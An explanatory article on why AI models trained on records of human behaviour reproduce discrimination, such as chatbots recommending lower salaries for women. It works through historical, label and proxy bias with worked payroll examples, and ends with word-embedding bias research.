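# Why AI trained on biased human behaviour reproduces discrimination, and why more data does not remove it

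## What a model learns from records of human behaviour

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Chatbots work this way, and so does much of the software that helps employers sort applicants and banks set interest rates. Many of the examples are behavioural data, meaning records of what people did or wrote, such as salaries, hiring decisions, arrests, clicks and text. Where people treated each other unequally, the records reflect that inequality, and a model that fits the records closely can repeat it in its predictions, advice and decisions.

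Salary advice is an everyday example. Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, asked several chatbots what salary a candidate should request in a job interview, giving the candidate's sex, the post and the city, and allowed only a dollar figure as the answer. In a number of fields, the figures for women were well below those for men. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, ran a much larger audit study, a test that changes only an identity cue in otherwise identical cases and compares the responses. Stating that the candidate was a man rather than a woman raised the recommended salary by $2,408 on average. Four models still recommended more for men when only a first name and matching pronouns indicated the candidate's sex, by $1,594 to $15,915 depending on the model.

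A model can learn a rule that women should ask for less from examples alone, without a programmer writing it. The questions are how this happens, and why the obvious remedy, a larger or more varied collection of examples, removes some kinds of unfairness but not others.

### How training works

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, starts with a simple example, the spam filter. People label messages as spam or not spam. The computer then finds features that tend to appear in the messages labelled as spam, such as a phrase about magic weight-loss pills or a certain sending address. The model is the set of these correlations.

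A company that wants software to estimate what an employee earns can train a model on its payroll, with each employee as one case. Every case has features, which are the facts the model may use (job title, years of service, office), and a label, which is the recorded answer the model should learn to predict, in this case the salary. The model is a calculation with adjustable numbers, such as the dollars it adds for each year of service or for working at head office. At first the numbers are arbitrary and the predictions are bad. The training program compares each prediction with the recorded salary and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over all the cases many times, until further shifts barely improve the predictions. Developers usually then test the model on employees whose records they kept out of training, to see whether it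 has found a pattern or only memorised the payroll.

No step in that loop checks whether a salary was fair. If the company paid women less for the same work, predicting lower salaries for women reduces the model's errors, so training adjusts the model to do that. Deleting the column for sex may not prevent this, because other columns can act as proxies, which are variables that carry information about a protected attribute such as sex. Career breaks and first names can both be proxies for sex.

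The company also has to choose a target, the quantity the model should predict. There is little disagreement about what counts as spam, but targets that describe people are often disputed. A "good employee" might be the one who sells most or the one who is never late, and the two choices favour different applicants. In the 1980s, a British medical school used its own past behaviour as the target. It had far more applications than places, so it built a program to sort them and trained it on admission files from earlier years. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background. The British Medical Journal, quoted by Zuiderveen Borgesius, concluded that the program was "merely reflecting" a bias that the school already had.

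A language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, is trained in the same way, with text in place of a payroll. In each stretch of writing, the features are the words so far and the label is the next word (or, more precisely, the next token, which may be a piece of a word). Because the labels are already in the text, nobody has to mark the examples by hand, and developers can train on a huge share of what people have written. Given the words "she asked her new employer for", the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and training raises the probability of the one the writer used. Learning grammar and facts improves the model's predictions, but so does learning what people tend to write about women's work and men's work. Sorokovikova and colleagues assume that text collections of this size contain stereotypes, and it is hard to see how such collections could avoid them.

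After the first stage of training, which developers call pretraining, a model continues text and may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer supplies sample answers, collects ratings of competing answers from people or other models, or writes rules for judging them, then adjusts the model's parameters again to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Developers can use this stage to reduce stereotyping, but the ratings are also behavioural data. If raters find advice about flexible hours more helpful when the user is a mother than when the user is a father, the model can learn that pattern from them. Audits of finished chatbots do not show which stage produced a given gap in salary advice.

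### Raw and adjusted pay gaps

The lower figure for women may simply be realistic, because women earn less than men and an accurate salary forecast would have to reflect that. The size of the gap depends a good deal on how it is measured.

The gender pay gap is the difference between men's and women's typical pay, usually expressed as a share of men's. The raw gap compares all men with all women in a broad group, whatever their jobs. For the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026) gives median full-time pay in 2025 of $1,089 a week for women and $1,326 for men. Women's pay was 82.1 percent of men's, a raw gap of 17.9 percent. The 2025 average leaves out October, when a government shutdown stopped the survey. USAFacts' *What is the gender pay gap in the US?* (2026), which uses the bureau's data, gives medians of $1,135 and $1,359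 for the third quarter of 2026, putting women's pay at about 84 percent of men's.

Other American measures differ even on whether the gap is widening or narrowing. The ratio of women's weekly earnings to men's fell from 82.7 percent in 2024 to 82.1 percent in 2025, according to IWPR's *The Gender Wage Gap by Occupation 2025*. *Amid Rising Costs* (2026), by the Center for American Progress, a policy institute, reports that over the same year the gap in annual pay among people who worked full-time all year narrowed, to 84 cents on the dollar. USAFacts puts the 2025 figure at 78 cents when part-time workers are included.

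Women in the European Union earned 11.1 percent less per hour than men, according to the latest official figures reported in The Brussels Times' *EU gender pay gap exposed as women earn 11.1% less than men* (2026). This gap is about two-thirds the size of the American one, but the two are not directly comparable because the European figure uses average hourly pay and the American figure uses median weekly pay. If men work longer weeks, that widens the weekly gap but does not necessarily affect the hourly one.

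An adjusted gap compares men and women who are alike in observable characteristics such as occupation, hours and experience. Its size depends on which characteristics the analyst holds equal, so there is no single adjusted figure to compare with the official raw ones. *The gender pay gap widened slightly in 2025*, from the American think tank EPI, reports that women earned 18.6 percent less on average after controlling for race and ethnicity, education, age, marital status and state, but not occupation or hours. This gap is no smaller than the bureau's raw one, though EPI compares averages and the bureau compares medians.

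Occupation explains only part of the pay gap between men and women. IWPR found that women earned less than men in each of the 20 occupations that employ the most women and each of the 20 that employ the most men. In management and professional work, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports median earnings of $1,903 for men and $1,443 for women, a ratio of about 76 percent, which is lower than the ratio for the whole workforce. This category is broad, however, and the men and women in it may hold quite different jobs.

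Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, divides the raw gender pay gap into three parts. One part reflects differences in the average characteristics of male and female employees. Another reflects different returns to the same characteristics, as when an extra year of experience adds more to a man's pay than to a woman's. The rest is unexplained and, according to the European Commission, is by far the largest part.

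That remainder may be discrimination, but "unexplained" only means that the variables in the dataset do not account for it. Surveys often lack a good measure of experience, so analysts use age instead, which overstates the experience of anyone who spent five years at home with children. Two people with the same job title may also differ in travel or night shifts, which the data may not cover. A positive adjusted gap is therefore weak evidence that an employer paid somebody less for being a woman.

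A small adjusted gap does not rule out discrimination either. Suppose a firm pays all its managers alike and all its clerks alike, but passes women over for promotion. Adjusting for occupation brings the gap to zero and hides the discrimination, which affects the occupations women hold. Adjustment can also hide the underpayment of whole occupations. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission lists the undervaluation of jobs that women traditionally do among the causes of the gap. EU rules accordingly require equal pay for "work of equal value", which covers different jobs that are comparable in skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions. A comparison within occupations cannot detect a breach of that rule between two occupations. The raw gap has the opposite weakness, because it can include more than pay discrimination. Eurostat, quoted in LSM's *Latvia trails rest of EU on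 gender pay gap*, called it a broader concept than discrimination in the sense of unequal pay for work of equal value.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Lawyers distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as sex or race, that is a legally or morally suspect basis for unequal treatment. Its American counterpart is disparate treatment, which, unlike the European concept, usually requires proof of intent. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage without a good enough justification.

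Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a firm that counts employees as good if they are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, traffic will make them late more often, and the firm will rate them lower even where they outperform their colleagues in other ways. This can happen without anyone at the firm thinking about immigrants. A pay model that lowers its estimate because a form lists someone as female resembles direct discrimination, while one that lowers it because of a career break looks more like indirect discrimination. Training can produce either, since both may improve the model's fit to the payroll data.

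### Equal errors, unequal predictions

The remaining defence is that the model is merely accurate. Suppose a company employs equal numbers of men and women, who do the same job equally well. Men earn $100,000 on average and women $90,000. In each group, the standard deviation, which measures how far salaries typically lie from the average, is $20,000. Four employees with the same averages and spread can represent the whole payroll.

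| Employee | Recorded pay | Predicted pay | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, short service | $80,000 | $85,000 | $5,000 too high |
| Man, long service | $120,000 | $115,000 | $5,000 too low |
| Woman, short service | $70,000 | $75,000 | $5,000 too high |
| Woman, long service | $110,000 | $105,000 | $5,000 too low |

The model's prediction is off by $5,000 for every man and woman, and its overestimates and underestimates cancel out within each sex. It therefore has no error gap, which is a difference between groups in how often or how far a model is wrong, judged against the recorded labels. Yet it predicts an average of $100,000 for men and $90,000 for women. That $10,000 difference is an output gap, a difference between groups in what a model predicts, recommends or decides. Comparing errors cannot reveal the unfairness, because errors are measured against the payroll, which is itself unfair.

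Subtracting $5,000 from each man's prediction and adding $5,000 to each woman's removes the output gap, because men and women with the same length of service now get the same figure. But the model then underpredicts men's recorded pay by $5,000 on average and overpredicts women's by the same amount, so a check for error gaps would flag it as biased against men. That is a real fault if the model is used to forecast next month's wage bill, but if it is used to advise someone on what pay to ask for, it is hard to see why matching the old payroll should count as being correct.

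Experiments by Sorokovikova and colleagues offer a rough real-world parallel. They had four chatbots answer multiple-choice exam questions under different personas, such as a woman, a Hispanic person or a refugee, and compared the scores. Only two of 720 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. When users with such identities asked for salary advice, 111 of 400 comparisons showed a significant difference. A developer who looked only at the exam scores would have found almost nothing wrong. The parallel is loose because the exam questions have correct answers and the salary question does not. Error in the salary advice therefore can't be measured, but anyone can still change the identity given in the prompt and check whether the recommended salary changes.

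## When accurate data still carry injustice

The invented company's payroll data cover the whole staff, and every figure matches what the firm paid. The $10,000 gap that the model reproduces is a real difference in pay. Researchers call this historical bias, meaning inequality in the world that appears in data even when the sampling and measurement are correct.

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, count historical bias among six sources of harm. They argue that the term "biased data" is too broad to help anyone repair a system, because different faults need different repairs. Three of the sources concern the data. The other three arise when developers fit a single model to groups that differ, when they test it on unrepresentative cases, and when people use it for a purpose it was not built for.

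### Telling the biases apart

Sampling bias is a mismatch between the people in a dataset and the population the model will serve. Suresh and Guttag call it representation bias and give the example of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs used to train image-recognition software. About 45 percent of the photographs came from the United States, 2.1 percent from India and 1 percent from China. Software trained on the collection was worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from India or Pakistan than in those from North America or Western Europe.

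Measurement error is the difference between a recorded value and the true value. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) mentions the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen. It missed low oxygen levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Errors that affect everyone equally do less damage. If a clerk mistypes salaries, too high as often as too low, the payroll data get noisier but the averages stay about right.

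Label bias occurs when the gap between the recorded label and the quantity of interest differs between groups. A court may want to predict who will commit another crime, but it has no complete record of crimes, so the developers of its software use arrests. Suppose two groups reoffend equally often, but the police patrol one group's neighbourhoods more heavily. That group will have more arrests, and a model trained on them will rate its members as more dangerous. The error comes from using arrests as the label for crimes, and it can occur even if every arrest record is correct.

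These categories overlap. An oximeter reading becomes a biased label when developers use such readings as the correct answers in training a model to predict blood oxygen. Li and colleagues treat this as one type of label bias. Another is prejudice among the people who assign labels. A third, which they call a construct gap, occurs when the label measures something other than what the developers care about, such as health costs instead of health needs. Pay and promotions have the last two problems when used to measure skill, because managers, whose judgments may be prejudiced, decide them, and because they are not the same thing as skill.

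Historical bias can remain after all of these faults are fixed. A perfect record of crimes would remove the label bias in the arrest example. Suresh and Guttag point out that such a record might still show more crime in poorer neighbourhoods, for historical reasons, and that a model trained on it could still harm residents.

### Image search for "CEO"

In 2018, women led 5 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should reflect that number. Results with one woman in twenty would depict those companies accurately, but could also reinforce the idea that a chief executive is a man. That would be a representational harm, which diminishes a group in people's eyes, rather than an allocative harm, such as being refused a job or a loan. Google had by then changed its results to show a higher proportion of women.

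If a journalist searches for images of "CEO" to find out who runs large companies, there is a fairly good case for showing 5 percent women, to match the Fortune 500. Results that were half women might even persuade some users that the inequality had gone. But many people who search for "CEO" presumably want a picture for a presentation, or want to see what the job looks like, and don't need the sex ratio of the Fortune 500. Suresh and Guttag leave the decision to the people it affects, and accept that those people's choice may conflict with the data even when the data match the world perfectly.

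They do not say what share of women would be right, and they could not have worked it out from the photographs. Anyone who calls an accurate result unwanted has to use a standard from outside the data.

### The formal definitions

The need for an outside standard is explicit in the definition that Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, gives. Historical bias occurs when a variable that matters for the task depends on a protected attribute, "but in principle it should not". One of Baumann's examples is the difference in average income between men and women. In a slightly simplified notation, the model for salaries is

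salary = N − β × A

where A is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, N stands for everything else that makes salaries vary, and β is the size of the historical bias. In the invented company, N has an average of $100,000 and a standard deviation of $20,000, and β is $10,000. If β were zero, men and women would have the same distribution of salaries. Researchers still work with this equation: *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) uses it to simulate loan applicants whose group membership lowers their salaries.

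The equation shows only that salary depends on sex. Whether it should is a moral question, as Baumann acknowledges, because calling the dependence a bias assumes that the groups have equal potential. Many variables depend on sex without anyone objecting. For example, nobody would want a medical model to equalize prostate cancer diagnoses between the sexes.

For label bias, Li and colleagues compare how often the label is right in each group. If L is the recorded label and T is the quantity of interest, there is label bias when

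P(L = T | women) ≠ P(L = T | men)

Li and colleagues' formula for label bias is too narrow because it compares only how often the labels are right in each group. If managers mark applicants as qualified or unqualified, and are right about 95 percent of the men and 85 percent of the women, their labels count as biased. But if they wrongly pass 10 percent of the men and wrongly fail 10 percent of the women, their labels are right for 90 percent of each group and count as unbiased under the formula, even though every mistake favours men. Li and colleagues also define label bias in words, as a systematic mismatch that works differently in different groups, and this definition is a better guide because it covers the second case.

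### A correct salary as a label

Salaries are amounts, so comparing the average size of the mismatch makes more sense than counting exact matches. That size depends on what the salary is supposed to measure.

| Question | Right answer, on average | Men's recorded pay, compared with the right answer | Women's recorded pay, compared with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does this firm pay? | $100,000 for men, $90,000 for women | Equal | Equal |
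| What is the work worth, if men's pay is the proper standard? | $100,000 for everyone | Equal | $10,000 too low |
| What is the work worth, if the firm should divide the same total equally? | $95,000 for everyone | $5,000 too high | $5,000 too low |

The same recorded salary is a sound label for what the firm pays but a biased label for what the work is worth. People can argue about whether the work is worth $100,000 or $95,000, but either way women's recorded salaries are $10,000 lower than men's relative to the right answer. Historical bias is a fact about how the firm pays people, given the belief that pay should not depend on sex. Label bias appears only when somebody uses those salaries to measure what the work is worth.

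The invented company pays two different wages for the same job done equally well, and at most one of them can be what the job is worth. The two questions are therefore separate, though an economist might object that work has no worth apart from what employers pay for it. That objection is more serious when people do different jobs, because someone then has to judge how a nurse's skills and responsibilities compare with an electrician's.

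### Why the data alone cannot show label bias

Li and colleagues state that nobody can tell from data alone whether label bias is present. Label bias depends on how the label relates to the quantity of interest, and the dataset normally contains only the label.

Suppose an auditor receives a file with the same averages and spread as the invented company's payroll. The firm may have paid women less and recorded this correctly. Alternatively, it may have paid everyone alike, while the file leaves out $10,000 of each woman's pay, perhaps an allowance that goes through another system. Baumann represents this second situation with another equation:

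recorded salary = salary − γ × A + noise

Here γ is the measurement bias. The averages in the file show only the sum of β and γ, which is $10,000 in both cases. The spread may not distinguish the two firms either. True salaries with a standard deviation of $16,000 and clerical noise with one of $12,000 produce recorded salaries with a standard deviation of exactly $20,000, because variances add. If the salaries and the noise both follow a bell curve, the two firms' files have the same distribution. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) likewise observes that, in the earlier version of Baumann's model, historical bias and measurement bias on the label are mathematically equivalent, and that the separate parameters only mark where the bias came from.

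Bank statements would distinguish the two firms, but the file does not include them. The auditor could ask for more columns, such as performance ratings, to find out whether the women do the job as well as the men. But the ratings help only if managers rate men and women by the same standard, so the auditor faces the original question again, now about the ratings. We know the answer for the invented company because the example stipulates it.

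The distinction matters in practice, even when the datasets look alike. Baumann simulated college admissions in which test scores accurately recorded skills that social barriers had made unequal. Removing group membership from the model's inputs changed nothing, because the scores already reflected the difference. In a second simulation, both groups were equally skilled, but the test understated one group's skills. Removing group membership then made the model less accurate and less fair, because a model given that information could correct for the faulty test. An admissions office that misjudged which situation it was in could choose a remedy that does harm.

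Some methods find bad labels without outside information. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) flipped 20 percent of the labels in one class of a dataset, then estimated how strongly each training example affected the model's predictions. In a collection of medical images, the flipped examples consistently had higher scores. This works when a wrong label clashes with the labels of similar cases. If a firm underpays every woman by the same amount, there is no such clash, and the method would be more likely to flag a woman who was paid properly.

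Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, also offer measures that detect specific data biases without outside sources. To study the effects of label bias, they change some of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones and treat the unchanged labels as unbiased. One of their datasets, Adult, comes from the 1994 American census, and its label records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, as 31 percent of the men and 11 percent of the women do. Li and colleagues use the same dataset to illustrate a construct gap, since the label is biased if it is meant to represent the income that people's skills deserve. The two papers are compatible because the label is sound as a record of actual income, and each team decided what it should represent before measuring anything.

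### Two assumptions about recorded differences

*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) concludes that any reasoning about discrimination in terms of a quantity nobody can measure needs an assumption about that quantity. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) set out the two assumptions that most of the field relies on in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. They separate the qualities a decision should be based on from the measurements available. For instance, a college may want persistent students, but it cannot observe persistence and has to use a questionnaire score instead.

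One assumption, called "what you see is what you get", holds that the measurements are accurate enough for recorded differences between people to reflect real ones. The other, "we're all equal", holds that groups are alike in what matters for the decision, and that a large recorded difference between them therefore comes from society or from how people made the records.

"What you see is what you get" means that the recorded gap between two groups nearly matches the real gap, and "we're all equal" means that the real gap is close to zero. Both can be true only if the recorded gap is also close to zero. A large recorded gap therefore proves that at least one assumption is false, but not which one. Both may be false, if there is a real difference and the records exaggerate it.

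A wrong choice harms people in either case. If the groups are alike and an employer trusts records that understate one group's ability, members of that group lose jobs they should have had. Friedler and colleagues show that when the groups do differ and the employer equalises their results anyway, members of the better-performing group can receive worse decisions than less able members of the other.

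They pair "what you see is what you get" with rules that treat similar individuals similarly, and "we're all equal" with rules that give groups similar results. That pairing can make individual and group fairness seem to conflict. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) uses the same two assumptions to argue that the conflict is only apparent, because either assumption can be built into either kind of rule. For example, an admissions office that thinks poorer applicants found a given score harder to get can allow for this when it compares two individuals. The disagreement is over whether the score was harder for them to get.

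"We're all equal" is also ambiguous. Friedler and colleagues allow it to mean that the groups are in fact alike, or that they differ for reasons outside anyone's control and a decision should treat them as if they were alike. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, think this confuses two claims, one about the potential people are born with and one about the abilities they have by the time an employer meets them. They use the term "life's bias" for whatever turns equal potential into unequal ability, such as worse schools or parents with fewer connections. If people routinely act on gender stereotypes, for example, men and women with the same potential may develop it to different degrees. One can therefore believe in equal potential and still accept that a recorded difference in ability is real.

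### The part of the pay gap that occupation and hours explain

Differences in occupation and hours account for part of the pay gap between men and women, and people who accept the same figures still disagree about whether that part is unfair. Suppose a man and a woman both earn $40 an hour, but he works 45 hours a week and she works 36. He earns $1,800 a week and she earns $1,440, or 20 percent less.

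Someone who thinks the recorded difference reflects a real one will say that he worked nine more hours and the firm paid him for them. Equal weekly pay would give him a lower hourly rate, which is hard to defend to anyone who works long weeks, including the women who do. The same argument applies across occupations, because some jobs need years of training or carry a risk of injury, and people weigh pay against other things they care about, such as a short commute or meaningful work. On this view, treating the resulting differences as an error means saying that those choices should not count. Someone can hold this view without believing that women are less able.

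The best argument on the other side is that the nine-hour difference is real but may itself have unfair causes. If the school calls the mother whenever a child is ill, and colleagues admire a father's long hours but frown on a mother's, then social norms produce the difference in hours. Similarly, a woman may not be an engineer because her teachers steered her away from engineering as a girl. When a couple needs one parent to work less, they also lose less money if the lower-paid parent does, so an unfair gap in hourly pay can produce a gap in hours that looks like a free choice.

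The payroll contains the numbers 45 and 36 whichever account is true. Better evidence can narrow the disagreement. If many mothers worked longer weeks once their town offered free childcare, it would be hard to argue that they had worked short weeks simply because they preferred to. But even if we knew all the causes, we would still have to decide which of them an employer should make up for. Friedler and colleagues, drawing on the work of John Roemer, trace the disagreement to different views about when in life society should equalize opportunities, after which people are responsible for their own choices. Knowing that the cause is unjust does not settle the remedy either. Hertweck and colleagues give two counterexamples to the natural rule that groups should be selected at equal rates if, and only if, injustice or faulty measurement caused the difference between them.

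European and American courts treat part-time work differently in discrimination cases, though they do not disagree about who works part-time. According to Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, the EU's Court of Justice takes part-time work into account when it looks for indirect discrimination. American courts have refused to apply disparate impact to part-time work, even though it matters more for women than for men in both the EU and the US.

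This dispute has little bearing on the salary advice in the audits. Sorokovikova and colleagues told the chatbots which post the candidate was applying for, so a difference in occupation could not justify a lower figure for a woman. Women's shorter average hours could not justify it either, since the question was what to request for that post. Even someone who thinks women choose their careers and hours entirely freely has no reason, on those grounds, to tell a woman to ask for less.

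## How a pay gap passes from records into predictions

A program that only reduces its errors on the invented company's payroll will predict $100,000 for men and $90,000 for women. Deleting the column for sex does little to narrow this gap.

### Why the best guess is the average

Programs that predict amounts usually measure error by its square, so that a miss of $10,000 counts four times as much as a miss of $5,000. Suppose the only feature is sex, so the model has to give every man the same figure, p. If m is the men's average salary, the average squared error for men is

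average of (salary − p)² = average of (salary − m)² + (m − p)²

The first term on the right is the spread of the men's salaries around their average, which does not depend on p. The second term is zero when p equals m and positive otherwise. The best single figure for men is therefore their average, $100,000. By the same argument, the best figure for women is $90,000.

With more features, the same argument applies to each combination of them. Among employees who share the features X, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of their labels Y. Statisticians write this average as E[Y | X], the expected value of Y given X. A flexible enough model approaches it with enough data. A real model gets only part of the way, because its data are limited and it may be too simple to fit every combination. A model that minimised absolute error instead of squared error would approach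 the median, and would reproduce the gap between medians.

The derivation assumes nothing about women or the value of their work. If the company had paid left-handed employees $10,000 less and recorded who they were, the same program would predict $10,000 less for them. The predictions can reproduce the prejudice of the people who set the salaries even if the programmer is not prejudiced and the algorithm has no built-in bias.

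Training picks up the pay difference between the sexes even though using sex makes the predictions only slightly more accurate. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is $20,000 when the model uses sex and about $20,600 when it predicts $95,000 for everyone. The two errors are close because salaries vary much more within each sex than between the sexes.

### Deleting the column for sex

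Without the column for sex or any other features, the model can only predict the overall average of $95,000 for everyone, so its output has no pay gap. Researchers call removing the column "blindness" or "fairness through unawareness", and most consider it naive because real datasets have other columns.

Suppose the payroll also records whether each of the company's 1,000 women and 1,000 men has ever taken a career break, and that 60 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men have. The break itself does not affect pay. Women earn $90,000 on average and men earn $100,000, whether or not they have taken one. The model without the sex column divides employees into two groups, those who have taken a break and those who have not.

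| Recorded feature | Women | Men | Average pay, which becomes the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career break | 600 | 100 | (600 × $90,000 + 100 × $100,000) ÷ 700 ≈ $91,430 |
| No career break | 400 | 900 | (400 × $90,000 + 900 × $100,000) ÷ 1,300 ≈ $96,920 |

Six in ten women get the lower figure of $91,430 and the rest get $96,920, so women's predictions average about $93,630. Only one in ten men gets the lower figure, so men's predictions average about $96,370, which is about $2,750 more. Deleting the column closed the whole $10,000 gap, but adding one irrelevant fact about each employee brought back 27 percent of it.

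The model now subtracts about $5,500 for a career break, although breaks don't lower pay at this company. When the data included the sex column, the best deduction for a break was zero. Without that column, training gives breaks weight because they partly indicate an employee's sex. This also lowers the predictions for some men. A father who once took time off gets a prediction of $91,430, while the model that used his sex would have predicted $100,000. A woman who never took a break gets a higher prediction than before.

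Deleting the column has also made the problem harder to see, because the company can't calculate the $2,750 without a record of who is a woman. Cofone describes this as a paradox in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*. A firm must not consider the protected attribute if it wants to avoid disparate treatment, but has to consider it to avoid disparate impact.

### Adding more columns

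Since sex is the only recorded fact that makes a difference to average pay in this company, every prediction of the blind model follows one formula:

prediction = $100,000 − $10,000 × (probability that the employee is a woman, given the features)

The model can estimate salaries only by estimating sex and converting that estimate into a salary, so anything that helps it tell women from men will widen the gap between the salaries it predicts for them.

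Suppose the company adds more columns that are as informative about sex as the career break. Each is true of 60 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men, none affects pay, and within each sex they are unrelated to one another.

| Number of such proxies | Output gap | Share of the original gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0% |
| 1 | $2,750 | 27% |
| 2 | $4,520 | 45% |
| 3 | $5,660 | 57% |
| 5 | $7,280 | 73% |
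| 10 | $9,040 | 90% |

"More data" can mean more people or more facts about each person. Adding people while keeping the single column would only make the estimate of $2,750 more precise. Adding facts about each person widens the gap in the predictions. It also brings the predictions closer to the payroll, so a developer who watches only the accuracy score will see each addition as an improvement.

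The table's weak point is its assumption that the proxies are unrelated within each sex, because real columns overlap a good deal. If exactly the same people had worked part-time as had taken breaks, a second column recording part-time work would add nothing and the gap would stay at $2,750. Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023) point out in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* that the textbook version of the argument relies on this assumption, which had rarely been checked on large real datasets. They used the health records of about 5.2 million American patients and tried to predict each patient's race, first from names and neighbourhoods, then with more than 1,000 further features such as allergies, diagnoses and insurance plans. The extra features added little, and the predictions remained quite noisy.

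This is good evidence against the idea that any big enough dataset reveals everyone's race. It is less reassuring about the datasets that employers use, because the comparison already included names and neighbourhoods, and a job application usually contains both. Cheng and colleagues also cite contrary evidence. In one study, software identified patients' self-reported race from X-ray images with scores of 0.91 to 0.99, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. In another, the ordinary inputs for pricing a mortgage predicted race better than the applicant's ZIP code, the variable most people would have worried about. How much of a gap comes back has to be measured for each dataset, and people seem to be poor at guessing which columns reveal race.

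### Discrimination that nobody intended

Career breaks were an easy case because they had nothing to do with pay, so the company could delete that column too without losing legitimate information. Most useful proxies also carry legitimate information. Evolv, a company that helped employers deal with staff turnover, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors of whether someone would quit. Where neighbourhoods are racially segregated, that distance also correlates with race. Evolv stopped using it, but other companies kept using it.

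The example comes from Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, prepared for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination. They see no obvious way to decide how strongly a relevant attribute must correlate with membership in a protected group before it becomes a concern, or how relevant it must be before an employer may use it anyway. The arithmetic above gives the size of the output gap that a proxy brings back, but someone still has to decide how much accuracy would justify that gap.

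Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, argue more broadly that discrimination by such systems is almost always unintentional. It emerges from the use of the algorithm rather than from a programmer's choice, which makes its source hard to find and hard to explain to a court. An employer could also search for proxies on purpose, to hide a prejudice behind a neutral-looking formula. Barocas and Selbst worry less about this because job discrimination is already difficult to prove, so a prejudiced employer has little reason to disguise it so elaborately. Unintentional discrimination requires only an ordinary dataset and a developer who wants accurate predictions.

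Their testimony distinguishes models that are "not good enough" from models that are "too good". A model that misjudges older workers because the company employed few of them is not good enough, and the law can deal with it fairly easily because the employer has trouble showing that it works. A model that relies on commuting distance is too good, because it works by picking up a real difference in how the trait the employer wants is distributed across groups. Under Title VII, the American statute on employment discrimination, an employer can defend a practice that disadvantages one group by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Developers choose these models because they predict the desired outcome, so part of this defence is ready before anyone sues.

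A more basic objection to the invented pay model is that the record it predicts so well is unfair. Barocas and Selbst describe the same fault in hiring. If an employer has consistently rejected applicants with degrees from women's colleges, a computer that learns from those decisions may reject such applicants too, using the college as a proxy for sex. (Predicting how well people later performed, instead of whom the employer chose, raises different problems.) Barocas and Selbst add that when past intentional discrimination produced the data, there is often no obvious way to adjust the data to remove it.

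Prince and Schwarcz (2020) expected discrimination by proxy to become a greater challenge as datasets grew and AI improved. That is plausible when the added columns contain new information about a protected attribute, but the patient records show that a thousand columns may add very little.

### The same mechanism in text

A language model predicts words instead of dollars, but its training leads to a similar result. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word the writer actually used, so a model pays heavily for calling something unlikely when it then appears. Suppose that in the training text the words "the manager picked up" are followed by "his" 60 times and by "her" 40 times. If the model gives "his" the probability q and "her" the rest, its average penalty is

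−0.6 × log(q) − 0.4 × log(1 − q)

This is smallest when q is 0.6. The best prediction is again the frequency in the records, given the context.

Someone can at least delete the sex column from a payroll, but in text that information is spread over pronouns, first names, and words such as "wife" and "maternity". If people tend to write lower salaries near women's names, a model can improve its predictions by learning to lower the figure after a woman's name. It can learn similar patterns for jobs and adjectives. If letters of recommendation call men "brilliant" and women "supportive" more often than the reverse, a name early in the letter helps the model predict a later adjective. Because any word in the context can shift the probabilities of the next one, a language model has an enormous number of possible proxies for sex.

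The best-known early evidence comes from *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017), published in *Science*. The researchers studied word embeddings, which predate chatbots. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers calculated from the words that tend to occur near it, so words with similar neighbours get similar lists. The researchers tested GloVe, a widely used embedding with 300 numbers per word, which others had trained on 840 billion tokens of web text.

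They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can. People are quicker when the categories that share a key seem to them to belong together, for instance flowers and pleasant things. An embedding has no reaction times, so the team used the similarity between two words' lists of numbers instead. For each first name they calculated

s = average similarity to career words − average similarity to family words

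The study used eight career words, including "salary" and "executive", and eight family words, including "home" and "children". The effect size is the average s of eight men's names minus the average s of eight women's names, divided by the standard deviation of s across all sixteen. It cannot exceed 2. In the preprint of the study, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) reported 1.81, so the men's names were much closer to the career words and the women's names to the family words. The harmless comparison of flowers and insects with pleasant and unpleasant words gave 1.50. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, with an effect size of 1.41.

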